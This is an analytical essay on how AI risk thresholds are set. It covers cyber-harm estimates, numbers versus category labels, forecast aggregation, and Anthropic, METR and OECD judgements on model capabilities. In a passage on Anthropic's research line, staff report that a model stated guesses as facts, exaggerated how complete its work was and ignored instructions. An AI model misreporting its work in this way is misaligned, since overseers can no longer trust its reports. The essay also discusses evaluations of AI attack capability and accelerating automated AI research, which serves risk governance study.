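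They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each one, they estimated how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, and $4 million of damage per success. They put the success rate of the extra attempts at 60%, because Mythos Preview had completed a long simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten tries. That gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year.

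The result then depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure scalar, a number that is 1 for public access and changes with the conditions of release:

| Who can use the model | Exposure scalar | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
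| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Some scalars vary by attacker, since a state agency can pass an identity check more easily than an amateur can. Anterola and colleagues compare the results with SB 53's figure of $1 billion. A company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to get below that figure. This is a useful target for a safeguard, because an auditor could try to measure how many bad actors get past the safeguard.

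Anterola and colleagues are open about how much of this they assumed. They chose the scalars themselves, without citing a source, and call them targets for auditors to check. They also chose the division into ten kinds of attack so that it would add up to $500 billion. They give single numbers where SaferAI's procedure calls for a simulated range, and leave out any benefit AI brings to defenders.

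The modelling choices matter as much as the inputs. The calculation counts only the extra attempts and assumes that AI doesn't change existing attackers' success rate. If AI also raised that rate from 50% to 60% for ransomware against large companies, the added harm from this one kind of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Estimates of the success rate also differ widely. Multiplying stage-by-stage probabilities, mostly taken from SaferAI's study of small businesses, gives about 8%, while the simulated attack gives 60%. Anterola and colleagues report the discrepancy but don't resolve it.

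The comparison with SB 53 is also weak because the law's $1 billion refers to property damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for a whole year. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each would add up to $1 billion, but none would come near the legal definition of a catastrophe. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from high-volume crime of this sort, committed mostly by attackers with little skill. The baseline also includes spending on defence, which SB 53 doesn't count. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only to indicate an order of magnitude.

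The conclusion about public access holds over the whole range of baselines, since even a $100 billion baseline gives $13.6 billion of added harm. But even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, the total is $49.9 billion, far above $1 billion, because most of the harm comes from kinds of attack that the test doesn't measure. The harm estimate therefore can't show where on that test the line should go.

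Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum line for cyber that a model crosses once it can complete the whole simulated attack at all, within a fixed budget of computing power. They chose this point because no model had managed it before 2026, rather than deriving it from expected harm, and they say the line would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

### Asking experts for the total

If experts have to supply most of the numbers anyway, one could describe the new model to them and ask how much damage it would do in a year. There is a good case for this, because someone who estimates the total can allow for effects that a chain of separate estimates leaves out. More criminals try an attack when it becomes more profitable, and victims spend more on defence as losses mount. Governments may also step in.

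These effects can change whether a model exceeds the tolerance. In the invented case with 1,000 attempts, the model added $60 million. If the higher success rate attracted another 500 attempts, it would add $110 million. If victims improved their defences so that only 3% of attempts succeeded, it would add $20 million, well below the tolerance. SaferAI's procedure does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect the two to be related. They also accept that splitting an attack into stages leaves out some routes that an expert would have included in an overall judgement. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the stages, and then the product of their estimates does not describe any real attack.

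Proponents reply that the total is harder to estimate. A specialist may know how often intruders get past a certain kind of defence but have little idea what worldwide losses will be next year. Two people who give different totals may have imagined different attackers, while their answers to a narrow question are more likely to be about the same thing. The research usually cited on this point, from 1988 to 1996, supports asking narrow questions, though it may not carry over to AI. Separate estimates also show which part of an attack contributes most to the increase, so defenders know where to spend money.

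However, agreement on the parts can be misleading. If specialists agree about each stage but would disagree about the total, they probably disagree about how the parts fit together, and the people who built the model have settled that question for them. SaferAI has not yet compared estimates built from the parts with direct estimates of the total. A fairly simple way to do so would be to ask the same panel for both and have its members explain any gap.

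The field has not settled on a method either. The EU's code of practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts and report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what it is. They also doubt that the nuclear approach transfers easily to AI, because engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail or be misused in ways that nobody has listed.

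Both approaches make predictions that people can check. One of SaferAI's scenarios predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms would notice a rise that large. A panel that estimated only the total could also turn out wrong, but it would be harder to find out which of its assumptions was wrong.

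## The case for reporting the number instead of the category

In the invented fraud case, the regulator tolerates $50 million of added harm. A model that adds $49 million needs no protections, but one that adds $51 million does, and it gets the same label as a model that adds $500 million. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell that the first two models add almost the same harm or that the third adds about ten times as much. A panel of specialists produced the estimates, and converting them into labels discards most of that information. Critics of categories would rather publish the number and let the people who rely on it set their own thresholds.

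### What a cutoff throws away

Medical researchers often turn a measurement such as blood pressure into "high" or "normal" before they analyse it. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, accept that doctors need such categories to decide whom to treat, but object to using them in research. Splitting a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution at its median keeps only about 65% of the efficiency of analysing the measurement itself, which they compare to losing a third of the data.

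Suppose researchers want to know how fast fraud rises with a model's test score. Their estimate of the slope is more precise when the scores vary more. If they sort the models into "high" and "low" at the median, every model counts as if it had the average score of its half. On a bell curve, those two averages lie about 0.8 standard deviations above and below the middle, so their variance is about 0.8 squared, or 64%, of the variance of the original scores (the exact share is 2/π). The missing 36% is the variation inside each half.

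The loss depends on the shape of the data and the number of groups. When most values are small and a few are very large, as in an exponential distribution, Royston and colleagues give an efficiency of 48% with two groups. Gelman and Park found in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* (2008) that using three groups recovers about half of what is lost with two. When the data follow a bell curve, comparing the top 27% of cases with the bottom 27% has an efficiency of 81%. Gelman and Park recommend such comparisons for explaining results to the public, alongside the full analysis.

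These figures slightly overstate how much information categories keep. *Gary McClelland agrees with me* (Gelman, 2015) includes McClelland's objection that the figures for extreme groups are exact only when the two quantities are uncorrelated, because grouping also changes the unexplained scatter. The same problem affects a median split, where a correlation of 0.5 lowers the share kept from 64% to about 57%, measured by the strength of the statistical test.

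A cutoff also distorts comparisons between individuals. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* lists the American categories for body mass index, which put "overweight" at 25.0 to 29.9 and "obesity" above that. Two people 1.75 metres tall with indexes of 25.0 and 29.9 are both "overweight" although their weights differ by 15 kilograms, while a gain of about 300 grams would move the heavier one into "obesity".

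Royston and colleagues expect most relations between a measurement and an outcome to be smooth. Harm from some AI abilities may instead jump at a certain score, since an attacker gains little from a model that fails at the last stage of every attack. A category with its cutoff at that score would lose no information, but nobody has enough data on harm from AI to show where a jump might be.

The loss matters most to anyone who later checks whether the labels were any good. If the record contains only "high" and "low" labels in equal numbers, a researcher needs about 157 cases to learn what 100 cases with scores would have shown. Serious AI incidents are rare enough that the extra cases would be hard to find.

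### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The median-split figure describes statistical analysis and may not apply to expert forecasts. A specialist who says "12%" may not know whether the truth is nearer 10% or 20%, and then rounding the answer to "unlikely" would lose no information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency.

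Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a band. With three equal bands, anything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They tried two, three and seven equal bands, as well as the seven unequal bands that define the phrases American intelligence analysts are told to use, such as "very likely". For each question, they calculated how much worse the rounded forecasts scored.

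| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

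The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy from rounding, partly because a few confident, correct forecasts raise their average loss. Someone who gives 97% to an event that happens scores 0.0009, and rounding the forecast to 75% raises that to 0.0625, almost seventy times as much. On the median question, rounding to two bands still made the superforecasters' scores 142% worse.

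Coarse labels therefore lose the most information from the best forecasters. Once Friedman and colleagues accounted for forecasting skill, education and numeracy predicted almost nothing about a forecaster's ability to make fine distinctions in probability. An hour of training in probability and working in a team both improved that ability.

Rounding forecasts to seven bands loses much less accuracy than rounding them to two. The official phrases reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. They reduced superforecasters' accuracy far less than seven equal bands did, because the official bands are narrow at the two ends. "Remote," for example, covers only 1% to 5%. Narrow bands at the ends matter for AI, where the worst outcomes are the least likely ones. Even "remote" would group a 1% chance of a catastrophe with a 5% chance, which carries five times the expected harm.

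Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs a project on early warning of mass killings, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The superforecasters' results support this, but for forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts into equal sevenths made the average score 3.4% worse and the median score slightly better. Many people are overconfident at the extremes, and a coarse scale helps them by making their forecasts less extreme.

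The study is a limited guide to AI risk. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, while forecasts of AI harm often concern events years away and may never be clearly resolved. Friedman and colleagues also rounded numbers that people had already given, so they didn't test whether people who think in words from the start make worse forecasts.

### One forecast, different cutoffs

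Even a perfectly accurate band can mislead a reader whose circumstances differ from those its designers had in mind. Weather researchers explain this with the cost-loss rule. Suppose protection costs C, and going without it means losing L if the event happens. Protecting costs C every time. Not protecting costs L multiplied by the probability of the event, on average. Protection is therefore worth buying when

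probability > C / L

Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that this rule gives the lowest cost over many decisions. If protection prevents only part of the loss, L is the part it prevents.

Two invented organisations use the same software and receive the same forecast of an attack on it. A hospital can take the software offline for $50,000 and avoid a $1 million loss, so its cost-to-loss ratio is 0.05. A shop would give up $30,000 in sales to avoid a $100,000 loss, so its ratio is 0.30. An official agency warns everyone once the probability of an attack passes 15%.

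| Probability of attack | Hospital's cheaper choice | Shop's cheaper choice | Official warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Wait | Wait | No |
| 10% | Protect | Wait | No |
| 20% | Protect | Wait | Yes |
| 40% | Protect | Protect | Yes |

When the probability is 10%, a hospital that follows the agency's category saves $50,000 but takes on an expected loss of $100,000. When it is 20%, a shop that follows the category spends $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. Lowering the agency's cutoff to 5% would solve the hospital's problem but make the shop's worse. Three bands with cutoffs at 5% and 30% would suit both, but not a third user with a cost-to-loss ratio of 0.12. If the agency reports the probability, each user can compare it with their own ratio.

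Carter made the same point about ordinary weather forecasts. A forecaster who announces "rain" only when rain is more likely than not effectively assumes a ratio of 0.5 for everyone. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives 0.1 as a typical ratio for people who use weather warnings. These people should protect themselves when the chance of rain reaches 10%, but the forecaster won't announce rain until the chance exceeds 50%.

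The amount of money saved by reporting a probability instead of a category varies. Carter calculated what pilots' decisions based on five-hour forecasts of cloud height in Seattle would have cost. Decisions based on probabilities cost 10.3% of the losses at stake, and decisions based on the most likely category cost 10.9%. The gain may have been small because the forecasts already came in five categories that matched the pilots' choices. More recently, *Decisions, decisions*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, compared the centre's single best forecast with a set of many forecasts from slightly different starting points, which yields probabilities. The set was worth more at every cost-loss ratio.

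The rule also assumes that users care only about their average cost. Stephenson simulated months in which a hazard had a 1 in 30 chance of striking each day. A false alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average cost, while a rate of 23% best limited losses in a bad month. Two users with identical costs may therefore want different cutoffs if one of them could not survive a bad month.

For AI, the rule works only if the number is a reasonably calibrated probability of a defined event within a defined window. The hospital can't compare a benchmark score of 70 with 0.05 until someone translates the score into a probability of harm, and SaferAI's experience shows how uncertain that translation is.

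### Levels that are not equal steps

People often treat level names as numbers, averaging them or assuming that moving from level 2 to level 3 is as serious as moving from 1 to 2. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found little basis for this. Most of them, 166, rely mainly on pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and just 14 of those justify the degrees by reference to earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. For the other 22, the designers used their own judgement, let a language model assign the levels, or gave no reason.

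For a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert the levels of a clinical scale, which runs from 0 to 3, into severity weights. The weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the steps between levels are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. On the raw scale, mishandling three cases at level 1 counts the same as mishandling one case at level 3. By the experts' weights, the single case is more than three times as bad as the three combined.

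The labels "High" and "Critical" don't show how much more harm the second one implies, and anyone who averages the OECD's five-level ratings is assuming that the levels are evenly spaced. Adding more levels would preserve more detail, but it would not fix this problem.

Publishing a raw score can also mislead readers. Yu and colleagues point out that a model whose toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily expose people to half as much harm. Pass rates can mislead too, because they don't account for how often users make each kind of request. In one set of results, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful requests and 2.2% of requests about self-harm, which makes the first problem look about twice as large. But real users make hateful requests more often. After adjusting for that, Yu and colleagues estimate about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hate and 1 for self-harm.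 Critics of categories should therefore ask for numbers in units that people can interpret, such as deaths, dollars or incidents per year.

### What defenders of labels reply

The simplest argument for keeping categories is that a duty requires a yes or no. A company either lets outside testers examine a model before release or it doesn't, and a court has to decide whether it broke the rule. The statistical guidance in *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* also treats categories as necessary for decisions, though not for analysis. A regulator can likewise work with the number until it has to decide, and still record the number afterwards. Some duties don't need a single cutoff, though. For example, the required hours of outside testing could rise with the estimated harm.

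Categories can also be built more carefully, by fitting their cutoffs to outcome data. In *Proposal of a General Framework to Categorize Continuous Predictor Variables*, Barrio, Roca-Pardiñas and colleagues (2024) agree that grouping loses information, but argue that doctors find rules based on groups easier to apply. Their method first fits a smooth curve relating the measurement to the outcome. It then places cutoffs so that a step function, which is flat within each group, follows the curve as closely as possible, and adds a cutoff only if the improvement in fit justifies it. They tested the method on 543 patients with chronic lung disease whom doctors had followed for ten years, and the resulting cutoffs agreed with those already in clinical use. AI developers have no comparable record of outcomes to fit a curve to.

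That shortage supports a different defence of labels. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, argues that when outcomes are few, a detailed model may be unstable and require assumptions that the data can't support. Cutoffs chosen in advance on clinical grounds may then be a sensible compromise. This is a good reason to avoid fitting detailed curves to a handful of AI incidents, but a weaker reason to withhold the scores, which researchers will need once there are more incidents to study.

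Others worry about false precision. Friedman and colleagues quote the US National Intelligence Council, which explained in 2007 that numerical ratings would "imply more rigor than we intend". But Friedman and colleagues found that the extra digits were informative in short-term political forecasts. The worry is more serious for AI harm, because the human and AI estimates in SaferAI's ransomware scenario were far apart. A single dollar figure would be misleading there, but a range would not. A label based on the same estimates would hide the disagreement.

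Readers may also misunderstand probabilities, for example by taking "10%" to mean "no" and feeling deceived when the event happens. But they misunderstand words too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

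Friedman and colleagues recommend printing the number beside the words, which keeps the label for people who need a quick answer or a legal trigger. For Anthropic's research line, the words "not crossed" alone would have hidden how close METR's estimate came to the limit. An agency could likewise tell the hospital and the shop "Medium: 15% chance of an attack within twelve months, plausible range 5% to 30%". The hospital would protect itself, and the shop would see that even the top of the range only just reaches its cutoff.

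## The case for letting informed judgement decide

Putting a figure such as 15% beside a label helps only if the figure is reliable. For many AI abilities nobody can produce a reliable figure, and the tests that might supply one stop being useful as models improve. Some organisations therefore treat scores as evidence and let people who know the models well choose the category, much as a doctor reads a blood test alongside the patient's symptoms.

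A score can also be high for the wrong reason. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign on its own. A version without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them, and because the targets were simulated people.

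A mechanical rule would have moved the model up a tier, but the company set aside a result that counted against its own product. Whether that decision reflected expertise or convenience depends on how good the company's reasons were and who could check them.

### How Anthropic judged its research line

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways: by AI that could replace its research staff, or by a dramatic speed-up in AI progress that probably comes from automated research. When it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model met neither condition. It saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and it did not consider the model close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

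The company gave most weight to its own experience. Its staff had used the model heavily in their daily work before release and found that it often stated easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored important instructions and kept retrying actions that weren't working.

Anthropic also used an internal test called CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers solved. Another model marks the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

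Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below an older model, Claude Opus 5, but staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be a quirk of the test. Here staff rated the model's ability above its score, so judgement doesn't always err in the direction that suits the company.

To judge the pace of progress, Anthropic relied on a capability index and on internal indicators that it mostly keeps secret. On the index, Mythos 5.1 roughly kept to the trend since April. Anthropic conceded that the indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect very recent acceleration.

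Automated tests of research tasks played little part in the decision. Recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them, so Anthropic no longer gave the results significant weight and did not run the tests on Mythos 5.1. METR had a similar problem when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. But only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so METR could not give a precise figure.

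METR also tested Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. The model did very well on a contest to speed up the training of a small AI model, where it could measure its own progress. It fell short of experts on open-ended research and on judging arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This supported Anthropic's first-hand impressions, though METR noted that it was not checking compliance with any threshold.

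Applying Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons required even more judgement. Mythos 5.1 passed the mark Anthropic had set for notable ability on a relevant automated test. Outside specialists then rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

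In another exercise, teams used the model to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the general microbiologists' plans from those of plant-disease specialists. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it rarely produced original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only experts would catch. The company restricted access to the relevant abilities anyway.

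### Acting when nobody can rule a level out

An unsure panel needs to know whether to favour the higher or the lower category. OpenAI favours the higher one, and it put Astra under its strictest security while it still could not rule out "Critical". Anthropic does much the same with its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it has "conservatively treated" recent models as if they had, and protects them accordingly.

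The cost-loss rule shows why extra protections can make sense even when the panel thinks the model has probably not reached the level. Suppose the protections cost $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if the model had the dangerous ability. They are then worthwhile whenever the chance that it has the ability is above 5%. A panel that puts the chance at 20% should add them, even though it thinks the lower category is four times as likely to be right.

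"Cannot rule out" is therefore a probability cutoff with no published value. A cautious panel might use the phrase for any probability above 1%, and a less cautious one only for those above 30%. The practice also becomes less useful as models reach the top scores on existing tests, because a company without hard enough tests can't rule out much. Every new model would then get the higher label, and the label would no longer distinguish the more dangerous models.

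Anthropic took the opposite approach to its research line, and because it was in doubt, it kept the label at "not crossed". Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November release, that this was a mistake. Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. By OpenAI's standard, that would be enough to treat the line as crossed. However, the estimate covers acceleration from any cause, and Anthropic's line also requires that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

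The difference may arise partly because a company is more willing to assume the worst when doing so creates little extra work. Anthropic already had the protections for its first biological line, and according to its system card, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a line once the relevant protections are in place. Crossing the research line, by contrast, would bring new obligations.

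### The OECD's panel

Anthropic's judges work for the company whose models they rate. The most developed attempt to use an outside panel instead is the AI Capability Indicators from the OECD, which does not sell AI models.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build the nine scales. Each scale has five levels, and each level has to differ from the one below in kind, not just in score. The experts then linked existing benchmarks to the levels. The middle levels often have standard tests, but the experts gave their own estimates for the higher ones. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024.

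OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the resulting levels and the reasons for them:

| Ability | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Wide knowledge and many languages, but weak analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good memory of past exchanges, but limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised planning systems excel in narrow fields, while language models are unreliable |
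| Creativity | 3 | Google's AlphaZero found surprising strategies |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with evaluating its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalises from what it has stored, but does not learn from interacting with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Copes with modest changes in lighting and appearance, but not large ones |
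| Manipulation | 2 | Works in highly controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Performs well in structured settings, but not on multi-step tasks |

Because the OECD published its reasons, outsiders can see where the judgement was close. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language, and chose 3 because the models had most of the abilities described there. The OECD's chapter on its method sets a stricter standard, which requires AI at a given level to be able to simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level. Strictly applied, that standard would have put language models at level 2.

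The ratings also mix different kinds of system. Creativity gets a 3 because of AlphaZero, although the overview describes language models as typically level 2. A reader who takes the 3 to describe chatbots will think the experts rated them higher than they did.

The bigger problem is age. The OECD published the ratings in June 2025, seven months after it had finalised them. In OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the project team left models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason through a problem before answering, to the next edition, and promised an update in early 2026. The 2024 ratings are now two years old, and AI has overtaken some of the reasoning behind them. The experts held that language models could not produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI has since helped settle a mathematical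 problem that had defeated people for 87 years. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

A panel that needs years to write its scales and months for review will struggle to rate models that companies replace every few months, though the OECD's plans included a monthly survey of experts that could shorten the delay. Anthropic's staff can judge a model within weeks, partly because they are already using it.

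### What METR accepted and questioned

The most detailed outside check on a company's judgement concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

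METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Its main criticism was of the answers employees could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, which therefore can't show that the risk is very low.

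METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced employees' answers. Employees read in the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the company's next safety level. The heading over the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them privately and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR warned that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result, though the summaries it received gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

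One of the five participants never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected to this in its original review, then dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The argument also had a gap, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. A model that can't replace researchers might still do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction, and METR pointed out that this could speed up progress enormously. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would show signs of automation before other risky fields did, but wanted an argument for it.

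METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's staff were therefore probably right, but this was a fairly easy case, so it gives little evidence of how a similar survey would perform with a model close to the threshold.

METR suggested remedies that would keep judgement and make it more precise. Employees could give any percentage, or at least have an option such as "<1%". Anthropic could survey more people, use neutral wording, and report how long each person had worked with the model. Percentages would also let someone later compare the forecasts with what happened.

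### Private evidence and falling confidence

Since February, Anthropic has become less sure of its verdicts on the research line:

| Date in 2026 | Subject of the judgement | Line crossed? | Anthropic's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Risk "very low" |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | No | Lower than for any earlier model |
| August | Models as of 15 July | No | Lower than in earlier reports |
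| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | "Uncertain" |
| 10 November | Overall progress and expected future models | Yes | Still assessing the data |

The same happened in biology. In June, Anthropic called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the line for new weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

As the judgements became closer calls, much of the best evidence stayed private. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported gains above the previous trend but attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the gains, who said that AI had not helped significantly. This was also the evidence Anthropic was "least able to substantiate publicly", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*.

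Letting outsiders in has only partly solved the problem. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but readers can't see most of the reasoning behind the figure.

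Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risk. This is a serious reason to withhold the details, but it does not explain why the company should have the final say on the category.

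Experts with access can still disagree. Most of the researchers who judged the July models leaned towards "not crossed", but Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the line looked "already" crossed after reading METR's October assessment, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three months of extra data probably don't explain the whole difference.

Mowshowitz calls such decisions "a function of vibes", though he concedes that they usually turn out well. He complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides, without having said which results would have changed its mind. Every model is only moderately better than the last, so a panel that compares each one with its predecessor may never find an obvious moment to raise the category. Anthropic's 85% mark on CoBench partly answers this complaint, because it shows staff what to expect of a model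 that could replace them. But it doesn't define what result would count as too much acceleration, and the test is private.

People who favour judgement can reply that it also allowed Anthropic to warn early, on 10 November, by counting the acceleration it expected from future models. Anthropic had admitted in a filing eight days earlier that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Still, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing doesn't give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

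The terms of outside review have improved since the spring. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the review. For the autumn assessments, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Readers can therefore tell how much of the case they are taking on trust, and for the October assessment they are taking most of it on trust.

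## Does the label depend on how judgements and scores are combined?

When Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, it counted how many had chosen each answer. If the employees had given percentages, as METR recommended, Anthropic would have needed a rule for combining 16 numbers into one. Forecasters use several such rules, and the results can differ enough to change a label.

### Five experts and a 10% line

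Suppose five specialists estimate the chance that criminals will use a new model in a major cyberattack within a year. They answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. A regulator requires protections if the panel's figure is 10% or more.

The mean of the five answers is 11.6% and the median is 5%, so the company must add protections if the mean is used but not if the median is used.

To take the geometric mean of odds, one first converts each forecast into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A forecast of 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and 40% becomes about 0.67. One then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which is 0.060. Dividing this by one plus itself gives a probability of 5.7%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same number, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this is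 the most natural way to think about the rule.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts made by AI models, also considers the harmonic mean, which is the number of forecasts divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Here it gives 2.7%. The table shows how each rule's result changes if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer is 90% instead of 40% | Lowest answer is 0.01% instead of 1% |
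|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmonic mean | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.05% |

One very high answer moves the mean more than the other averages, while one answer close to zero has a large effect on the geometric and harmonic means. Neither moves the median. If anyone answers exactly 0%, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other answers are.

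Whether the mean or the median is better depends on why the experts disagree. If the person who said 40% has watched the model break into a company's network and the others have not, taking the median discards the panel's most useful answer. If that person misread the question, one mistake triggers a legal duty when the mean is used. SaferAI's simulation picks a specialist at random each time, which for a probability amounts to taking the mean.

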